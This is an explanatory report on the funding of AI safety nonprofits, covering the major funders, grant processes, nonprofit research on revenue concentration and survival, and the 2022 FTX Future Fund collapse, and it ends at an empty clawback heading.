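# Donor dependence and organizational fragility in AI safety nonprofits

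## How AI safety nonprofits are funded

AI safety nonprofits are charities, research institutes and small projects that try to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, such as its use in making weapons or a loss of human control over AI systems. Most rely on grants, and few earn much from customers. A large part of the grant money comes from a handful of funders, so one grantmaker's decision can provide or remove most of an organization's yearly income. An organization's main funder is the one that provides the largest share of its income, and funder concentration is the extent to which its income comes from a few funders.

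AI safety nonprofits do roughly four kinds of work: research, policy, training and shared infrastructure. Redwood Research designs safety measures that should hold even if an AI model tries to get round them. The Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and Lightcone Infrastructure maintains LessWrong, the forum where much of the field debates. Many organizations do several of these things. FAR.AI, which began in 2022, runs a research team, a series of workshops and a shared office in Berkeley. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it also announced a governance team and a fellowship programme.

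Much of the work AI safety nonprofits do has no natural buyer. Epoch AI gathers public data on how fast AI is advancing, which governments and newspapers use freely, and Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) notes that there is often little commercial incentive to produce such data. A policy group could sell advice to AI companies, but it would then have trouble presenting itself as their independent critic. Some safety work does have a market, since companies will pay for reliable code. Theorem, which develops ways to prove mathematically that AI-written code does what it should, started as a research nonprofit and is now a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator.

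### The funders

The largest funder by a wide margin is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It gives mostly on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and a pace of over $1 billion for 2026, with $352 million in August alone. These totals cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and seem to exclude policy grants. Some of the commitments pay out over two or three years, so the totals are higher than what grantees receive in a given year. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, and according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million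 from them that year across all its causes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. It recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside count, sorted the 89 recipients by their work and estimated that about $29 million of this went to AI. For 2026, SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including $6 million to $12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

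The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raises money from donors and regrants it, mostly in small grants, many of them to individuals. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. The fund gave out perhaps $3 million in 2025, and its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. Of the remaining balance, about $2.8 million will go to existing applications and similar projects and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

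Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, favours academic research. Its first AI safety programme was worth $10 million. In its 2026 call, it offered grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another, without stating a total. Nonprofit research organizations could apply as well as universities.

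Government money is more recent and is mixed with money from other sources. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total to date at £27 million, with no yearly figure. That total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from other companies and philanthropies. Technion's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) describes a joint 2026 funding call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, a British government research agency and a private foundation.

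Foundations with ties to AI companies may soon outspend all of these except Coefficient Giving. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. Zaremba uses the term to cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety, and gives no breakdown of the grants. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. How much of that might reach safety nonprofits is unknown.

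The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, provides a like-for-like comparison, but many of its numbers are the compiler's best guesses.

| Funder | Type | 2025, $M | 2026 (expected), $M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and others | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Company-linked foundation | 0 | 250 |
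| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | Mainly one donor | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform shared by several donors | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Family science foundation | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund | about 10 (average raised per year) | no estimate |
| Manifund | Open platform with individual regrantors | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training nonprofit that also makes grants | 0 | 4 |
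| LTFF | Regrantor, closing | 3 | no estimate |

The 2025 column adds up to about $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving provided a little over 70%. Its share falls to about 56% in the 2026 estimates, though its own giving more than doubles. Both percentages are rough. Some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact and BlueDot then makes grants, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess at the size of one part of a much wider programme. Coefficient Giving would still rank first in 2025 after any plausible correction.

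### From application to renewal

SFF publishes enough about its process that a reader can trace a single grant through it. One of its 2025 recipients was AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research, a small joint effort on technical standards for AI.

The application form is open all year, and submitting it also requests a Speculation Grant. This is an advance that one of a group of trusted individuals can approve without waiting for the full round. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval. Applications that do not receive a Speculation Grant are not guaranteed consideration in the main round. AI Standards Lab received a $10,000 advance.

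A dozen evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, then reviewed the applications for the 2025 round in three tracks: a main one and two smaller ones on fairness and freedom. For every application, each recommender drew up a marginal utility function, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding, and revised it after talking to the others. Tallinn drew up similar functions for how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software used all these functions to calculate grant amounts, which Tallinn could adjust. AI Standards Lab was allocated $328,000, with $197,000 through the freedom track, $131,000 through the fairness track and nothing through the main track. The zero may mean only that the other tracks had already filled the need, but the split suggests that the outcome can depend heavily on who the evaluators are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's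 split was even more uneven, with $1.56 million of its $1.61 million coming from the three recommenders in the freedom track.

An SFF round lasts six to eight months, and payment follows the announcement. Applications for the main 2026 round were due by 22 April, with decisions expected in September. Some of the money may also be conditional. Of AI Standards Lab's $328,000, SFF offered $100,000 as a matching pledge, which pays out only as other donors give. Excluding that pledge and the advance, about $218,000 came without conditions.

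Reporting requirements vary with the type of grant. Funders that pay for a specific project usually want a report afterwards on the work and the spending, while grants that support an organization as a whole tend to require less reporting.

Past grantees have to apply again from the beginning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells them that earlier funding does not predict a new recommendation, since the recommenders change with each round and the rules often do too. The amount available also varies. According to the totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF's rounds came to about $42 million in 2023, including some $10 million that a partner programme organized, and about $24 million in 2024. The total rose to $35 million in 2025, against a forecast of $10 million to $20 million. Although the surprises have mostly been favourable, charities can't count on them when they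 set their budgets.

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, so a grant often begins with a conversation, and a staff member then investigates the organization. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides that investigator. Within 12 days of a first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million start-up grant for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The British programme instead runs a two-stage contest. It received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals, and made 60 awards.

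Grants vary just as widely in size and length. SFF's 2025 recommendations average a little under $400,000 per recipient, and the Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to fall below $150,000. Coefficient Giving's 226 public AI grants of 2025 average about $1.8 million by the bulletin's figures, and its recent large grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Schmidt Sciences grants last one to three years. SFF has lately held one main round a year, which in practice puts its grantees on a yearly cycle.

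### Kinds of money and kinds of organization

The terms of a grant can matter as much as its size. General support is money that the recipient may use for any purpose. METR, which tests what AI models can do, received $548,000 in general support from SFF in 2025, part of it as a matching pledge. A restricted grant ties the money to a named project. Schmidt Sciences funds specific research proposals and allows no more than 10% for indirect costs, so a nonprofit with a $1 million grant can put at most about $100,000 of it towards rent, accounts and management. A nonprofit with only such grants might have plenty of money for research and still be unable to pay its director. Some grants combine the two approaches. SFF's grant to the RAND Corporation was for general support of one centre there, so the centre can choose how to spend the money, but RAND can't spend it elsewhere.

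Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on the unrestricted money it already has. A charity with $600,000 of unrestricted money and costs of $100,000 a month has six months of runway. A reserve is unrestricted money held back to absorb a loss of income, such as $300,000 that the same charity's board sets aside in case its main funder leaves. A new restricted grant adds to neither figure, although it may pay for expenses that unrestricted money would otherwise have covered.

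Many small projects have no legal status and rely on fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers grants on a project's behalf, usually for a percentage of the money. For example, $328,000 for AI Standards Lab went to a sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund won't recommend a grant to an independent researcher who has no sponsor, so a project that loses its sponsor can also lose access to its funder.

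In the United States, funding also depends on an organization's tax status. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income, but the charity may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without those limits, but gifts to it are not deductible. Some groups have both kinds of organization. The Center for AI Safety is a 501(c)(3), and its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4). In 2025 SFF recommended $289,000 for the first and $772,000 for the second. Groups that lobby have fewer potential funders, because private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying and many prefer to give only to charities.

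### One funder or several

In a 2025 essay, Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety needs more funders because it and Good Ventures provide a large share of the field's philanthropy. It admits that it was slow to see that technical safety research was becoming more productive. In the meantime, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller pooled fund, had been paying for some of that work. Coefficient Giving also acknowledges that Good Ventures does not suit every grantee, including some conservative policy groups, and that a group working on European policy is better off with recognizably European donors. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. Coefficient Giving has an interest in this argument, since it advises donors and would like more of them to share the cost, but it makes its case partly by acknowledging its own mistakes,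 which few funders do.

Adding a second or third funder has drawbacks, however, and for some kinds of work there may be no second funder. Each one brings another application and another set of preferences, often for much less money. A director who spends a spring on an SFF application may win a few hundred thousand dollars the following autumn, part of it conditional. A three-year grant from one funder that knows the work can leave an organization with more time to plan than three one-year grants from funders that are unfamiliar with it.

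Relying on one funder can be a sensible way to operate, or it can make an organization fragile. The difference must depend largely on how much warning the organization gets before the money stops and whether anyone else would pay for the same work, not just on how many funders it has.

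## What research on nonprofits says about relying on one source of money

Researchers have studied for decades whether charities do better with one source of income or several, mostly by analysing American tax returns. Much of the work builds on a 1991 paper in which the economists Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang tried to predict from a charity's accounts how badly a financial shock would hurt it. They called a charity vulnerable if it would probably have to cut services as soon as its income fell, and they looked for four signs of this: too little equity, revenue concentrated in few sources, low administrative costs, and low or negative operating margins.

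Equity is what a charity owns minus what it owes, and a charity with plenty of it can sell assets or borrow to get through a bad year. The operating margin is the share of income left after expenses. A charity that normally runs a surplus can give that up before it cuts its programmes. Concentrated revenue is a risk because losing one source takes away a lot of income at once. Low administrative costs are also a risk, although donors usually admire them, because a charity that spends little on administration has little to cut except its programmes. By these four measures, a charity with one funder and large savings could be safer than a charity with five funders and no savings.

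The four signs have a mixed record of predicting trouble. Denison, Yan and Butler (2019) review several tests of them in *Managing Risk and Growth of Nonprofit Revenue*. Mark Hager found in 2001 that they predicted closure for some kinds of arts organization but not for others. In 2013 Gordon, Fischer, Greenlee and Keating compared them with a model for forecasting corporate bankruptcy and concluded that neither worked well for nonprofits. Their expanded model, which also included commercial income and endowments, did much better.

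The sign about administrative costs has some later support. Lu, Shon and Zhang (2019), in *How Do Nonprofits Fail?*, found that charities were less likely to close as pay and fundraising rose to 26.4% of their expenses, and more likely to close as the share rose further. Their measure of pay averages only 5.3% of spending, so it probably leaves out most of the payroll, and the exact turning point means little. Still, a funder that caps indirect costs, as Schmidt Sciences does at 10%, may be keeping its grantees' overhead too low.

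### Measuring concentration

Tuckman and Chang also brought the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) into research on nonprofits. Economists had used it since the 1940s to measure how far a few countries dominate trade or a few companies dominate an industry. For a charity, the index is the sum of the squares of each source's share of income. A charity that gets 70% of its income from one funder, 20% from another and 10% from a third has an HHI of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. A charity with a single source scores 1, and one with four equal sources scores 0.25.

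Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest share. If the charity in the example replaced its two smaller funders with thirty donors who each gave 1%, its HHI would fall only from 0.54 to about 0.49. It can't go below 0.49 while the main funder provides 70%. Small donors may still be worth having for other reasons.

If the whole AI safety field were one charity with the 2025 income in the funder table above, its HHI would also be about 0.54. With the 2026 estimates, it would be about 0.38, mainly because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation would provide more. Both figures rely on the guesses in the table, and an individual organization's funding can be far more or less concentrated than the field's.

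Many studies reverse the index so that a higher number means more diversification. They subtract the HHI from 1 and divide by the highest possible result, which is 1 − 1/n for n sources, to get a score from 0 to 1. With three possible sources, the charity in the example scores 0.46 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.69.

The result depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a source. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) compares two imaginary organizations, each with an income of $100. Organization A receives $1, $49 and $50 from its three sources, and organization B receives $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher combines the first two sources, both organizations have an HHI of 0.50. If the researcher counts all three separately, A has an HHI of 0.490 and B has 0.375, so B is more diversified. Researchers often combine sources this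 way because the most accessible tax data put individual gifts, foundation grants and government grants under one heading.

### Arguments for several sources and for one

The argument for having several sources of money usually rests on two theories. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the first, resource dependence theory, in the 1970s. It deals with organizations that need resources other people control, such as a charity that gets most of its income from one funder, which gives that funder power over it. A charity with other funders can turn down bad terms more easily and has somewhere to go if one funder loses interest. The theory also covers how a charity may change its goals to suit a funder.

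Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 that an investor can get a steadier return by holding assets that do not all rise and fall together. *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* (Choi, 2025) explains how researchers applied this idea, known in finance as portfolio theory, to charities. For a charity, the return is enough stable income to keep its services running, and the risk is unpredictable swings in income. If a government grant ends, donations or fees may hold up. The argument assumes that the sources do not move together.

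A charity, however, has to persuade each funder to give and then keep it satisfied, whereas an investor can add a company to a portfolio in seconds at almost no cost. Critics of diversification therefore point to its transaction costs. Frumkin and Keating, for instance, found that concentration has advantages because it keeps administrative and fundraising expenses down.

In Nonprofit Quarterly, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager present the arguments for and against diversifying funding to practitioners. Diversifying can be difficult because skill at one kind of fundraising does not transfer easily to another, and government contracts often require the most work on applications, monitoring and reports. Some new funding also costs more than it brings in. For example, a government grant may not pay the full cost of the service it requires, so the charity has to cover the rest from its unrestricted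 money.

Income from one source can also reduce income from another, which economists call crowding out. Hung and Hager give the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop and then ignores a fundraising appeal because he feels he has already done his part. The museum makes $15 on the book and loses a $150 donation. The equivalent for an AI safety nonprofit would be a second funder that declines to give because it expects the main funder to cover the gap.

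Hung and Hager add, in favour of diversification, that raising money from many sources makes a charity better known, and that well-connected nonprofits tend to last longer. They judge the arguments for and against diversification to be about even.

### The chance of losing a funder

A charity that spreads its income across several funders is less likely to lose all of it at once, but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any given year. A charity with one funder then has a 10% chance of losing all its income that year. A charity with four equal funders that decide independently has a 34% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.9⁴) and a 0.01% chance of losing all four (0.1⁴).

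The average loss is 10% of income a year in both cases. The charity with four funders faces smaller, more frequent losses instead of a rare disaster. Losing a quarter of its income is painful, but a charity with six months of runway could cover that gap for two years.

Now suppose one shared cause, such as a crash in technology shares, would make all four funders leave together. If each funder's 10% risk of leaving comes entirely from that cause, the charity's chance of losing everything is 10%, the same as with one funder. If the shared cause accounts for about half of the risk and has a 5% chance of happening in any year, the chance of losing everything is about 5%.

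| Funders, each with a 10% yearly chance of leaving | Lose at least one | Lose half of income or more | Lose everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, independent | 27% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Four equal, independent | 34% | 5.2% | 0.01% |
| Four equal, about half the risk shared | 23% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Four equal, all the risk shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

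The second row shows a common situation in AI safety, where an organization has one main funder and a couple of smaller ones. The smaller funders almost eliminate the chance of losing everything, but the chance of losing most of the income stays at 10% because it depends only on the main funder. Whether 30% of the old budget is enough depends on the organization. A research group might keep a third of its staff, while an office with a long lease might not survive.

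If funders leave independently, each with probability p, the HHI determines how much a charity's losses vary from year to year. The standard deviation of the share of income lost is √(p(1 − p) × HHI). With p at 10%, that is 30% of income for a charity with one funder, 22% for the charity with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and 15% for the charity with four equal funders. The formula doesn't hold when the same event could make several funders leave, so a low HHI can understate the risk.

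The risk also builds up over time. A single funder with a 10% chance of leaving each year has a 41% chance of leaving within five years. A charity with four such funders, each independent of the others, has an 88% chance of losing at least one in that time, but only about a 3% chance of losing all four if it never replaces any.

These calculations assume that each funder has a 10% chance of leaving, but the chance surely differs between funders. A foundation that has backed a group for eight years and knows its work may have a 3% chance of leaving, while a new funder on a one-year grant may have a 40% chance. A charity that replaced half of the steady funder's money with money from the new one would have a better HHI but a larger expected loss. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to maintain four funder relationships.

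### What happened to real charities

A 2019 meta-analysis by Hung and Hager combined 296 estimates from 40 studies. Charities with more diversified income were in slightly better financial health on average, though the link was weaker in studies of American organizations. Researchers have used "financial health" to mean revenue growth, steady income, assets, margins and survival, and diversification might well help with one of these and hurt another.

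The best-known study of revenue stability, by Carroll and Stater, used American data from 1991 to 2003 and found that charities relying equally on earned income, investments and contributions had less volatile revenue. Chikoto and colleagues tried to reproduce this with tax data on 103,701 nonprofits and four versions of the diversification index, which split income into 3, 4, 7 or 13 streams. In the full sample, they found no link between diversification and volatility with any version. Among nonprofits that depended mainly on earned income or on investments, those with more streams within that type had more volatile revenue.

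The choice of sources may matter more than their number. Mayer, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of revenue diversification on expected revenue*, compared ways of reaching the same level of diversification. A charity that replaces some of its earned income with donations can expect steadier but lower revenue, while one that replaces investment income with donations can expect steadier and higher revenue. These findings fit the portfolio argument better than a rule that more sources are always safer.

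The evidence leans towards concentrated income being better for growth. Chikoto and Neely found in an earlier study that revenue grew faster at nonprofits with more concentrated income, although Denison and colleagues report that the effect reversed in the long term. In the larger 2016 study, with income split into 7 or 13 streams, a fully diversified nonprofit grew about 7 or 8 percentage points less between 1998 and 2003 than a fully concentrated one. With 3 or 4 streams, the difference disappeared. With 13 streams, the gap was about 16 points among nonprofits that relied mainly on several kinds of donated money, the group most like AI safety organizations. It was about 20 points among those that relied on earned income and about 45 among those that relied on investments. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a charity that has found one enthusiastic funder will grow quickly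 and look concentrated as a result.

The Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit consultancy, has made the most popular case for concentrated funding. Its 2024 study covered 297 American nonprofits that had started since 1990 and grown to at least $50 million in yearly revenue. According to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, 269 of them got at least 60% of their revenue from one category, such as government or earned income, and that category provided 90% on average. Philanthropy was the dominant category for 33 of them, compared with only two in a similar study in 2007. Bridgespan advised nonprofits seeking growth to concentrate on one or two categories and build the skills to win that funding.

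Bridgespan's sample is a weak basis for that advice because it includes only organizations that succeeded, leaving out charities that concentrated on one category and then failed. Bridgespan's follow-up, *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025), examined a random sample of 175 organizations in civil rights, the environment and youth services. One category provided at least half of the revenue for 74% of them, 11% had a mix, and 15% did not publish enough to classify. Among those with usable data, the concentrated share was about 87%. The researchers found no correlation between an organization's size and its reliance on one category. If small nonprofits are about as concentrated as large ones, concentration can hardly explain why the large ones grew.

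The follow-up suggests that concentrated funding is normal. Civil rights groups, which often do advocacy that governments and companies avoid paying for, relied mainly on foundations. An AI safety nonprofit that lives on grants is in a similar position, and its funding mix probably depends more on who is willing to pay for the work than on any decision by its board.

#### Survival

Lu and colleagues studied survival using records on 272,729 American public charities from 2005 to 2015. They counted a charity as dissolved if it failed to file with the tax authority for three years in a row, lost its tax-exempt status and never got it back. By this test, 9,663 charities, or 3.5%, dissolved. They then used a Cox model, which estimates how a characteristic changes a charity's risk of dissolving in a given year if it has survived until then. Their measure of diversification ran from 0 to 1 and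 covered four categories of revenue: contributions, fees for services, investment income and everything else.

In any year, a charity with income spread evenly over all four categories had a roughly 40% lower risk of dissolving than a charity with only one (a hazard ratio of about 0.60), after allowing for size, age, debt, location and field. Few charities could move from one extreme to the other. A more realistic increase of one standard deviation in the diversification index goes with a risk about 13% lower. The risk across the sample was only about 0.7% a year.

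Smaller and younger charities were more likely to dissolve, which matters for a field as young as AI safety. Charities that earned most of their income from fees had about a 6% lower risk of dissolving than the rest, but few AI safety groups can fund themselves that way. A charity that finished its mission or merged with another could count as dissolved, and the researchers describe their results as correlations. A failing charity may lose its minor sources of income before it closes, so concentration could be a result of its decline. Lu and colleagues used each charity's income mix from the year before, but a decline can take longer than that.

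Smaller studies disagree with one another. Bielefeld found in 1994 that nonprofits that closed had fewer income streams than those that survived, while Walker and McCarthy found in 2010 that community organizations with varied income were not significantly more likely to last. On the whole, the evidence links diversification across categories of income to modestly better survival and probably to slower growth.

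#### Recessions

Choi tested whether diversification still steadies revenue in a recession, using data on about 10,600 American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. Before the recession, more diversified nonprofits had steadier revenue, but this benefit disappeared from 2007 and had not returned by 2012. When Choi counted only the two worst years, 2008 and 2009, as the recession, diversification was associated with more volatile revenue. One explanation from portfolio theory is that sources that normally move separately can all fall together in a crisis, as in the bottom row of the table above.

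Choi's sample leaves out organizations that reported in fewer than seven of the nine years. These must include many that closed during the recession, so the study is better evidence about survivors' income than about which organizations survived. The effect of diversification also varied by field. Arts nonprofits and those working on public and social benefit gained from it before the recession but not during it, and afterwards it made their revenue less steady. For education, health and human services, it made no significant difference. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which covers 11,335 American emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020, reports that diversification harmed their finances.

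### Categories and funders

Almost all of these studies measure how concentrated a charity's income is by category of source, not by individual funder, and this limitation matters a great deal for AI safety. A charity with equal grants from three foundations has an HHI of 1.0 by category, because all its money comes from foundations, but 0.33 by funder. A charity whose only funder is one foundation has an HHI of 1.0 on both measures.

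The same organization can have quite different concentration scores in different studies. Suppose an AI safety group receives 70% of its income from Coefficient Giving, 20% from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and 10% from small individual donors. Its HHI by funder is about 0.54, counting the small donors as one source. Under the five categories in Bridgespan's 2025 study, 90% would probably come from foundations and 10% from individuals, which gives 0.82. Under the four categories Lu and colleagues used, all of it is contributions, which gives 1.0. Bridgespan's *Funding Strategies of Large US Nonprofits* (Kelley, Isom and colleagues, 2024) combines foundation grants with individual gifts of $10,000 or more, so a group with five wealthy donors and three foundations could count as fully concentrated.

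Bridgespan defines concentration in both of its studies as focus on one category of funding, and it notes in the 2025 study that organizations funded by foundations often work hard to attract many of them. An organization can therefore follow the advice to concentrate and still have ten funders. An AI safety director who cited that advice as a reason to stay with one foundation would be misreading it.

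Lu and colleagues' findings are just as easy to overgeneralize. A charity that went from one foundation to six would look the same in their data. Their hazard ratio of 0.60 is evidence for adding fees or investment income, which most AI safety nonprofits can't easily do. Even the 13-stream index that Chikoto and colleagues used, the most detailed of those described here, separates government grants from other gifts but puts all foundations in one stream.

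The studies provide only indirect evidence about a field with one main funder. They show that some types of income are steadier than others and that sources can fail together, and they suggest that managing many sources has drawbacks. None of them measures what happens to a charity when a funder that provides 70% of its income leaves. The calculation above is a better guide to that, provided the probabilities used in it are realistic.

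Category concentration still matters to AI safety, because funders in the same category are more likely to cut their giving for the same reason. Most of the field's money comes from private philanthropy, and much of that comes from fortunes made in technology. A group with four such funders giving equal amounts has an HHI of 0.25 by funder, but its real position is somewhere between the third and last rows of the table.

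### The federal grant terminations of 2025

Choi found that government grants were among the steadiest sources of funding during the 2008 recession, when emergency federal spending supported many nonprofits. In spring 2025, however, the Trump administration cancelled many Justice Department grants, some of them partway through their terms.

One of the grantees was Equal Justice USA, a criminal justice and racial justice group in New York founded in 1990. Roll Call's *With Justice grants rescinded, nonprofit will shut down* reports that the group lost $2.4 million when the department ended two of its grants. The larger grant, worth $2.9 million, was due to run until September 2026 and had $2.1 million left. The other was worth $867,000 and had $326,000 left. The group closed in August 2025 and laid off dozens of staff.

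Its chief executive, Jamila Hodge, said that nobody there had expected new grants from the administration, but they had not expected it to take back money already awarded. A charity that expects a grant to lapse in September 2026 has more than a year to look for a replacement or wind the work down. If the funder cancels the grant midway, the charity loses the income that was to pay the staff it has already hired for the project.

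Having two grants gave Equal Justice USA little protection, because both came from the same department and were ended by the same policy. The loss also affected other organizations, since the larger grant paid for Equal Justice USA to fund and assist five community groups in Louisiana. Several grantees sued to reverse the terminations, but a judge dismissed the case, and the appeal was still pending when Equal Justice USA closed.

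Before the federal money stopped, private funders had already begun to withdraw from racial justice work, and Hodge said the group had a plan to get through that decline. Roll Call does not give the group's total income, so we can't tell how concentrated its funding was. But it had at least two kinds of funder, and both turned away from its cause at about the same time.

Few AI safety nonprofits depend on federal grants, but many hire staff based on awards that cover two or three years. If the funder pays in yearly instalments and can stop them, the money promised for later years adds nothing to the organization's runway until it arrives.

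## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund, 2022

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and stopped work that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt. The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm. Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded FTX in 2019, provided most of the foundation's money, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions. At its launch, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million within the year and possibly as much as $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Even the lower figure is more than twice the total of SFF's 2023 rounds.

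The fund's stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Besides AI safety, its interests included pandemic prevention, economic growth and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many AI safety donors and staff come from that movement.

The fund started with a team of four under Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. The team was too small to investigate hundreds of projects closely, so it tested ways of giving that took less staff time. An open call ran for three weeks from 28 February and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69, or about 4%. In a regranting programme, more than 100 people each received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars and recommended grants from it. The staff checked these recommendations mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and typically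 approved them within 72 hours. The staff also chose 25 grants and investments themselves, and these received more than half of the money.

By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) gives the same totals, from archived copies of a website that no longer exists. The fund's own breakdown shows how much went to AI:

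| How the fund chose | All grants | Total, $M | AI grants | AI total, $M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

The dollar columns do not sum exactly because of rounding. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Nearly four-fifths of the AI grants came through regrantors, and these averaged about $180,000. Across the whole fund, 119 grants were under $50,000, totaling about $2 million. Grants that small tend to go to individuals and new projects, which rarely have savings.

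The total had reached $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations, including a $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so better indicates what AI safety nonprofits and researchers stood to lose.

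### The bankruptcy

In November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on a possible conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda. He is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud (*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*).

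The Future Fund's staff resigned at almost the same time. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) dates the resignation to Thursday 10 November, and Reuters dates the announcement to the following day. Beckstead and four colleagues wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Grantees therefore lost their funder and the people who knew their work within about a day, with no final payment or time to adjust.

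### Promised, spent and expected money

Some grantees lost money that the fund had promised but not paid. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge in October 2022, after winning a Future Fund grant of $158,000. He needed it for annual tuition of about $33,620 and an annual stipend of £18,000. The grant had not arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. The deadline came 81 days after the bankruptcy filing, too soon for a student in his position to complete an SFF round, which takes six to eight months.

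Other organizations had already spent their money when they learned that they might have to pay it back. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to the charities it rates most highly, received $1.5 million in FTX money through another charity, the New Ventures Fund. GiveWell passed the money on in May 2022, six months before the collapse. The bankruptcy estate nonetheless proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds in May 2024, and the estate agreed not to pursue the charities that had ultimately received the money.

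A third group had hired staff or made plans based on payments due later. The clearest documented case is ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that had a multi-year grant from Building a Stronger Future, another of Bankman-Fried's philanthropic bodies. It had already put together a team for the work when it learned that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Fortune reports that ProPublica's leaders told staff they would use other resources to keep the project going. The newsroom had many donors, so it could make a promise that a two-person research group that had just hired a third person could not.

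A single organization that relied on the fund might have had to repay an instalment it had already spent, gone without a second it was waiting for, and still owed rent on a lease it had signed in expectation of a third.

### How clawback works

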